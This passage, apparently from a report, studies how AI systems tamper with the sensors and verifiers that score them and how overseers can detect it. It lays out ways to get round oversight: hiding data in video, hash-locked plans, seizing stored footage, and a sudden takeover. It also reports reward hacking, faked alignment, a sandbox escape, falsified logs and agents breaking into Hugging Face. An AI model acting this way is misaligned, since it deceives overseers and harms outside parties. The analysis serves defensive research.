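Running the experiment through the AI's own sensors and motors might prevent this, because damage to them would also hinder the AI, but ARC gives three reasons why it may not work. The AI may by then be acting through other tools or copies of itself. It may alter its sensors so that they look harmless to people but still carry the information it needs, for example by hiding data in the fine detail of an ordinary-looking video. Or it may tamper even though doing so leaves it less able to act.

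An AI that has to show that something is wrong could also use the experiment to tamper with an intact vault and then display the damage. If it can do this in any vault, overseers can't tell from the result whether the vault had been tampered with earlier. Overseers could allow only experiments simple enough for people to understand, but those may not expose a sophisticated attack.

ARC then considers using the length of the experiment as evidence. Exposing tampering that has already happened might take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so a vault would be suspicious if a short experiment revealed trouble. This test fails if thorough tampering takes a long time to undo. In ARC's example, an AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering, and the result takes *N* steps to undo.

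| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 200 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 |
| 3,100 | 300 |

The simple attack in ARC's example takes 200 steps and is easy to expose, because undoing it takes only 10. ARC says that after 1,100 steps of tampering, undoing the work would take longer than tampering from scratch. But undoing it takes 100 steps, which is still less than the 200 needed for the simple attack. The test fails only after more than 2,100 steps, when *N* exceeds 200. (The figure of 1,100 would be the turning point if an attack from scratch took 100 steps.)

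ARC's conclusion survives the correction, since a patient enough AI still ends up with a vault that passes the test. The correction also suggests testing often as a precaution. If overseers in this example ran the experiment every 2,000 steps, the AI would never have enough time to hide its tampering, because undoing 2,000 steps of tampering takes only 190 steps. Nobody knows whether real tampering follows anything like this formula, but frequent checks leave less time to hide tampering whatever the formula is.

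ARC's last proposal is to interrupt or slightly alter a plan and observe the result. To fake a picture, an AI has to specify what the picture should show. If someone changed that specification a little, the camera might show something physically impossible, and the overseers would realise that the original plan involved a faked picture.

The counterexample is an AI that first calculates a hash of its next 50,000 actions, then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the hash. If an overseer changes action 34,279, the device stops the AI and no tampering occurs, so the overseer learns nothing from the altered plan.

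This device would defeat the experiment, but a judge looking for avoidable oddities would have good reason to reject the plan, since an honest AI has no use for such a device. ARC's more realistic version is harder to deal with because the plan falls apart without anyone having designed it to. In a chaotic environment, a change at step 17 may make the action planned for step 140 impossible, and many honest plans are equally fragile.

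### When every sensor agrees

Tampering is hardest to judge when every reading is good and nothing in the record looks odd. The remaining evidence is in the predictor itself, which may represent tampering internally even though its forecasts look normal. In 2023 Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test whether people could use a predictor's internal state to detect tampering.

Each example in the datasets consists of a text and several yes-or-no measurements. A *real positive* is an example whose measurements are all good because the desired outcome occurred. In a *fake positive*, the measurements are all good even though the outcome did not occur. The experimenters know whether the outcome occurred in each example, but they give the detector that information only for a *trusted* set, whose examples are simple enough to rule out tampering. For the rest, the detector has only the texts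 and measurements.

In the dataset closest to the original thought experiment, a short program represents the vault as a list containing an object called a diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and three measurements check the highest shine of any object in the list, the highest hardness, and the list's printed description. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description.

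Another dataset contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to deceive the auditor instead of earning the money. GPT-4 also supplied the auditor's findings and the true outcome.

The text dataset is more artificial. A model rewrites a passage by following a list of conditional instructions, and the detector has to determine whether the last condition held. If it did, the new passage should contain joy, predictions and a reference to a film, but the other instructions can add similar content.

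In the last dataset, the measurements are software tests. One function is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first instead, and it passes because the tests only add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. The tests are weak rather than tampered with, but the detector faces much the same problem.

Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements. They then attached *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal state, and trained them in several ways:

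- One probe learned to tell trusted cases from cases in which the measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and the hope was that the probe would also recognise successful attempts.
- Another learned to tell trusted positives from all other positives, on the theory that the fakes would look least like the trusted ones.
- For a third, the experimenters first erased the part of the internal state that indicated whether all the measurements were good. They then trained the probe to predict good results on trusted cases, so that it had to rely on something else.

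A fourth method retrained the whole model but excluded the untrusted positives when training it to predict the overall result. The experimenters hoped the model would then base a prediction of a good result on the outcome itself and not on clues to tampering.

| Dataset | Best results without the true answers |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | All four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | The three probes beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers |
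| Text properties | Two of the probes beat the baselines, again well short |
| Function correctness | No method beat the simplest baseline |

The datasets may partly explain the failures. In the text and software cases, measurements often disagree for reasons other than tampering, so a disagreement is only weak evidence of it. The models were also worse at predicting those measurements.

Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the diamond dataset, the probe trained on disagreements scored 0.93 with a small model, and the probe trained on trusted and untrusted positives scored 0.91. Performance was similar when the programs used kinds of action that were absent from the detectors' training data.

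A score of 0.93 is too low for a very conservative standard. If the detector's outputs for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95 per cent of the fakes would mean rejecting about a third of the real positives. The check in the earlier example, with its false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, would need a score above 0.995. With the costs and rate of tampering from that example, the best cut-off for the 0.93 detector would reject only about 1.6 per cent of real positives but miss just over half of the fakes.

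Setting the cut-off is difficult when nobody knows which cases are fake. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of all the positive cases and treated the lower curve as the fakes. They aimed to miss 5 per cent of the fakes, and the two probes missed 3.8 and 3.5 per cent. They warn that this may be harder with real data, where the scores could form more than two clusters.

The experimenters wrote or generated all the tampering in this study in advance, so nobody was trying to evade the detectors. An AI under training might learn to evade them. It would also learn to avoid failed attempts at tampering, leaving few disagreements for training the best probe. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or train a copy of the AI to tamper somewhere it can do little harm.

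Later work has not produced a dependable detector. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many ways of using a model's internal state to flag cases that differ from those in its training. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. The researchers conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake. A threshold of 0.1 per cent makes sense only when a great deal is at stake, and they conclude that such uses probably require better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

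### What audits make possible

A stricter judge usually rejects more honest work as well as more tampering. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ask when training can reduce tampering without also reducing honest work. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program such as a test suite decides whether each answer passes. They study wrong answers that pass, whether or not tampering is the cause.

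Even a complete record of training can't reveal whether the verifier passed any wrong answers, if the record's only information about correctness is the verifier's decisions. Suppose the same training runs twice, with the same random choices, in a world where every passing answer is correct and in a world where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the model changes in the same way and the two runs leave identical records. A monitor that reads only this record has to reach the same verdict in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

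For the same reason, no method that relies on the record alone can guarantee fewer false passes without risking correct answers. If the verifier accepts both answer A and answer B, a change that makes B rarer helps if B is wrong, but does harm if B is correct and A is wrong. Collecting more of the same verifier's decisions doesn't show which answer is wrong. Everitt and colleagues proved a similar limit for agents with corrupt reward sensors.

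The proofs don't cover monitors with extra information about the task. For example, an overseer might know that an honest repair never needs to replace the testing software, and the pass marks don't contain that information. The proofs are therefore a reason to search records for oddities rather than to give up on judging them.

Moya and colleagues get their extra information from *audits*, which reveal whether a passing answer is correct. Their method computes the change to the model that would make the audited false passes less likely, then removes any part of that change that would alter how fast the overall pass rate is growing. Every passing answer is either correct or a false pass, and they assume that the verifier accepts all correct answers. So if the pass rate grows as before and the correction lowers the rate of false passes by one percentage point, the rate of correct answers rises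 by one point as a result.

The removal step matters. In a simplified experiment, a correction without it initially made correct answers rarer as well as false passes.

They also tested the method on a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest, so copying the hint always passed. The model started from a mixture of demonstrations, of which 30 per cent were correct, 30 per cent were false passes and 40 per cent were failures.

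| Training method | Correct answers on test problems |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| Verifier, with audits of all passing answers | 97.2% |
| Verifier, with audits of a random quarter of them | 95.2% |

With the verifier alone, 99.4 per cent of answers passed, so nearly all the passes were false. Auditing a quarter of the passing answers gave almost all the benefit of auditing every one. A conservative standard therefore doesn't have to discard much honest work if overseers can find out the truth about a random sample.

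Random selection is important because the method's guarantee doesn't cover answers that have no chance of being audited. Very sparse audits also give noisy corrections, so an individual correction may fail to reduce false passes. But auditing even a quarter of passing answers would take 2.5 million audits in a training run with 100 million attempts, roughly the number that Reflection reports for its Beam model, and a pass rate of one in ten.

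The digit task was also easy, and the model began with plenty of correct demonstrations. When an AI can barely do a task honestly, a correction has few correct answers to reinforce. The audits were always right, too. If an AI can deceive the auditors, they will label its tampering as correct, and the method will not suppress it.

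## How hardening can fail and what the signs are

All the measures described so far, including those that protect the records, assume that the AI's score depends on what the sensors measured. That assumption can fail even if every sensor works perfectly.

### When a reading is whatever ends up in the file

Suppose the vault's predictor has learned from a million files of camera footage. It may have learned to forecast either what the camera will capture or what the file will contain when the training process opens it. Nobody altered any files during training, so the two forecasts always matched, and we can't tell from the predictor's accuracy which one it learned. The forecasts differ only for a plan in which the AI seizes the computers and replaces the footage with pictures of a diamond, and a predictor of files will forecast perfect results for that plan.

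In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano gives two big reasons to fear relying on hardened sensors. One is that if a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset, then any successful AI rebellion is also undetectable tampering, because the AI can erase what the sensors recorded.

Adding sensors doesn't help, because an attacker that controls their shared dataset can replace 20 sensors' files as easily as one sensor's.

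Overseers might try to correct the predictor by altering the working files in some episodes and training it on a sealed copy of the original footage. A predictor that forecasts the working files would then make mistakes, but one that forecasts the sealed copy would not, and it would still give a perfect forecast for a plan to seize that copy. Any correction has to reach the predictor as data, so the ambiguity returns. Christiano expects even deeper ambiguities in practice, so he prefers methods that don't rely on strong assumptions of this kind.

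Overseers can test for this problem by telling the predictor about a harmless future edit, such as a clean-up program that will brighten dark frames overnight. If they ask what the camera will capture and it forecasts the brightened frames, it has probably learned to forecast files. If it forecasts the dark frames, that is weaker evidence that the problem is absent, because the predictor may treat a takeover differently from a routine edit.

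The best practical response is to limit the AI's time and reach. If a coding task takes ten minutes and a separate machine scores it immediately, the AI has about ten minutes to take over that machine, whereas it has five years if overseers judge a company by its profits after five years. A short deadline makes a takeover much less likely to score better than honest work, though it leaves open what the predictor has learned. The deadline helps only if training uses the score as first recorded, not a version that someone could change later.

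### Good service followed by sudden failure

People can repair only the weaknesses they notice. The Alignment Research Center post warns that repeatedly improving and hardening measurements can lead to AI systems that work well for a long time and then abruptly disempower humanity.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that out of every million plans, 1,000 involve tampering that the sensors eventually reveal and one involves tampering that no sensor reveals. Each round of repairs stops 90% of the visible tampering and none of the invisible tampering.

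| Rounds of repair | Visible tampering per million plans | Invisible tampering per million plans | Invisible share of all tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |

The repairs are worth making, since they cut total tampering from 1,001 cases per million to 1.1. But known incidents fall 10,000-fold, while the most dangerous kind of tampering is as common as before. Overseers who judge safety by counting known incidents would feel confident enough to give the AI far more important work.

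A planner that always picks the plan with the highest score could also change its behaviour suddenly. Suppose honest work has a 95 per cent chance of producing good readings, while a complete takeover has a 20 per cent chance with this year's model, 60 per cent with next year's, 90 per cent with the one after and 97 per cent with the fourth. The planner works honestly for three years and then attempts a takeover. There may be no half-successful takeovers to warn anyone first, because a plan that the sensors would expose gets a low score.

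Christiano imagines this happening across a whole economy. AI systems run factories, advise investors and audit one another, and people judge them by results. At first there are obvious failures, such as a factory that colludes with its auditors. People respond sensibly by correcting the audits, penalising fraud they discover later and installing more cameras. Machines gradually take over building and maintaining the sensors, and people lose the ability to tell a real warning from a baseless one. Eventually the machines disable the sensors everywhere at once, and the reports remain excellent. Christiano expects a better outcome than this, mainly because he thinks people would have longer to solve the problem.

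One early sign would be that staff find new faults faster than they can repair them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening at the company in spring 2026. Anthropic was producing training environments, which combine tasks with the means of scoring them, faster than it could check them. Reward hacks and configuration errors were appearing faster than staff could fix or remove them. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks.

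Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Planted faults can test whether reviewers make this mistake, just as they can test red teams. Someone eventually found all of the faults described at Anthropic, so they can't be used to estimate how many others remained undetected. They show that a company can lose control of its repairs while its models keep improving.

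Freezing changes, as Anthropic did, gives people time to catch up. They also need repairs based on a principle, such as separate grading, to reduce the invisible tampering in the table. Such repairs can stop attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### Safety that depends on the defender staying ahead

Hardening makes tampering score worse than honest work, but the planner still chooses whichever scores higher. Suppose tampering has a 90 per cent chance of producing good readings and honest work has a 95 per cent chance. If a storm then cuts the power to half the sensors, or someone discovers a fault in the sensors' shared software, the chance for tampering might rise to 97 per cent, and the same planner would tamper.

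Christiano's other big worry is a world where the most capable AI systems all "want" to tamper and only the balance of physical power prevents it. He finds this frightening to imagine, and it seems highly unstable to him because a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could tip that balance. He admits that his unease is vague and that careful thought about the actual risks might dispel it.

The danger is greater if many systems choose in the same way. If a bank's alarm fails overnight, most of the bank's 1,000 employees still won't steal. But 1,000 copies of one planner, facing the same choice, would all start tampering as soon as tampering scored better than honest work. The defenders' advantage therefore has to last without interruption. An advantage with a 2 per cent chance of being lost each year has about a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30 years.

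Overseers can run drills to test whether the sensors are the only thing preventing an AI from tampering. In an isolated copy of the system, they can switch off one sensor at a time, let the AI find out, and see whether it begins to tamper. Tampering would show that only the sensors had been preventing it, but a drill without tampering is inconclusive because the AI may have recognised the drill.

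They can also make the AI lose its ability to act whenever too many sensors stop working. This protects against a power cut, but it doesn't help when people wrongly believe the sensors are secure, because nothing then appears to have gone wrong. It is better to combine hardening with training that makes the AI less inclined to tamper, so that a lapse in the defences doesn't immediately lead to an attack.

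### When training rewards a successful attack

Rewarding a successful attack encourages similar attacks. In some experiments, it has also led to misbehaviour mostly unrelated to the original task.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a language model information about ways to hack rewards and then trained it in some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to fake agreement with its training, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, although the training tasks were ordinary coding problems.

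Anthropic's post of August 2026 describes a related experiment on a model comparable to its large Opus models. The company trained it in 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found vulnerable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public models all misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change. But Anthropic chose every environment for its flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a few flawed environments would do among thousands of sound ones.

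Cheating can also spread from one AI to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, researchers trained a small model to cheat on coding tasks and gave other models ten of its passing programs as references for new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9 per cent of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. On hard tasks, cheating sometimes continued through a chain of models after the original cheater was no longer in use. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the justifications for one trick became more common and more persuasive. Reviewing the code before accepting it reduced the cheating, but some reviewing models also rejected honest programs.

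Training doesn't always produce cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports many attempts to produce it in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the experimenters told them to look for hacks. Small models may not find enough exploits for training to reinforce, so this result gives little reassurance about stronger models. OpenAI's technical report on an incident in July 2026 says that cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

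A useful warning sign is a model using a trick where it can't increase its reward. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed a model leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training to return to a version from before the habit appeared, and it changed the environments. Repairing the verifier alone may not have been enough, because Lu and colleagues found that late repairs left a model's tendency to cheat on new tasks intact.

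Another response is "inoculation prompting", which Anthropic lists among its research from October 2025. Researchers train a model on examples of cheating but add prompts that ask it to cheat. The model does not learn to cheat in general, plausibly because it learns to follow a request instead. This method can limit the spread of bad behaviour, but it does not fix the weaknesses in the sensors.

Rewarded cheating isn't the only source of such behaviour. A later assessment by Anthropic examined models that had broken into real systems during tests. The models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and the company found no single cause for this. The habit appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on.

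### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit software flaws and had relaxed some of its usual safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

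METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. They had quickly found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their records too and reject answers obtained improperly. So they looked for ways to falsify those records or fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face for clues. OpenAI's scorer did not check the records, so this effort gained them nothing.

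OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions, which it calls a primary driver. But it also says that many agents kept attacking for days after finding the correct answer, because of what they believed about the scorer. That fits METR's explanation better.

The incident is discouraging for hardening because the agents thought they faced an extra sensor and responded with more elaborate tampering. Many of them may have been unable to solve their tasks honestly. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

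If a task is impossible, overseers can't make tampering harder than doing the task. They therefore need to check that tasks are solvable, as Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do, and give the AI an acceptable way to report that it has failed.

The two investigations differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. METR found small falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, whereas OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both could be right if the logs correctly recorded what an agent sent and received, but not what ran in between.

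The break-in is strong evidence that these agents would tamper with a scorer even when doing so harms an outsider. METR says they recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. The break-in is much weaker evidence that they were trying to escape human control. In the cases METR saw, the agents that discussed falsifying records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. METR's investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

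The conditions were also unusual. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack other systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with a public product's instructions and surrounding software. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but it suggests the models' restraint depends heavily on their instructions.

Models' motives are hard to establish because investigators rely heavily on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic at first accepted its models' statements that they thought the systems they attacked were simulated, but later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. One of its new monitors made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested it on the record of an attack. The monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the target was simulated, so it would have missed a real break-in.

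OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and staff rebuilt the software that hosted the message board. This erased the board, but the leaders handling the outage did not know what it had been for, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

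### How long hardening might serve, and what to track

Christiano thinks that even in fairly pessimistic cases, people may be able to manage these problems for a long time, perhaps until AI is well beyond human ability. He also considers hardening more plausible if people use AI in ways that give it few rich opportunities to tamper. Repairing one function in a sealed environment gives an AI far fewer of these than running a company does. Cryptographic tags like the one proposed for the diamond might extend that time for some physical sensors.

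Since nobody knows how long that period would last, overseers need measurements that could warn them before it ends. One such measurement is how often each new model defeats an unchanged set of sensors. If overseers repair the sensors between tests, they can't tell whether a change in the success rate comes from the repairs or from the model. So they should keep a frozen copy of the sensors, leave it out of training, and give every model the same access and number of attempts.

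Small samples can hide a dangerous trend. If one model succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts and the next in 3 per cent, 300 attempts each would produce about three and nine successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 3,000 attempts each, the expected numbers are 30 and 90, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

Anthropic used a repeated test of this kind after its own incidents. In a simulation based on one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems. The company's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and none of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real. Repeating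 the same test can therefore track a known danger, but overseers also need to keep adding new situations.

Overseers should also count how many new types of exploit appear in each round of attacks. Suppose a round produces 200 successful attacks, and 12 of them are the only examples of their type. The chance that the next successful attack will be of an unknown type is then about 12 in 200, or 6 per cent, by a standard statistical estimate. If this figure rises when a new model joins the attackers, the new model is finding weaknesses that earlier ones missed. A fall is less informative, because the attackers may have run out of ideas while the sensors still have weaknesses.

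Comparing scores with the results of independent inspection can reveal tampering that the sensors miss. In some training runs in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the ordinary verifier's pass rate rose while a stricter verifier still passed almost nothing. Someone who saw only the ordinary verifier's pass rate would have thought the models were learning to program.

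Inspecting a random sample of passes is enough to estimate the gap. Suppose the pass rate rises from 40 to 70 per cent of attempts, while the share of passes that inspectors confirm falls from 95 to 60 per cent. Real successes have then risen only from 38 to 42 per cent of attempts, while false passes have risen from 2 to 28 per cent. The inspectors need evidence that the AI can't alter, so in the vault example they must go in and test the diamond themselves. If they rely on the same footage as everyone else, they will confirm successful forgeries too, and the gap won't show up in their results.

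Overseers should decide in advance which results will stop the work and who has the authority to stop it. They might halt training if false passes exceed 1 per cent of attempts, or if an agent communicates through an unapproved channel. Work should resume only after someone can explain how the behaviour arose, because repairing the visible damage may leave its cause in place, as happened at OpenAI in early July.
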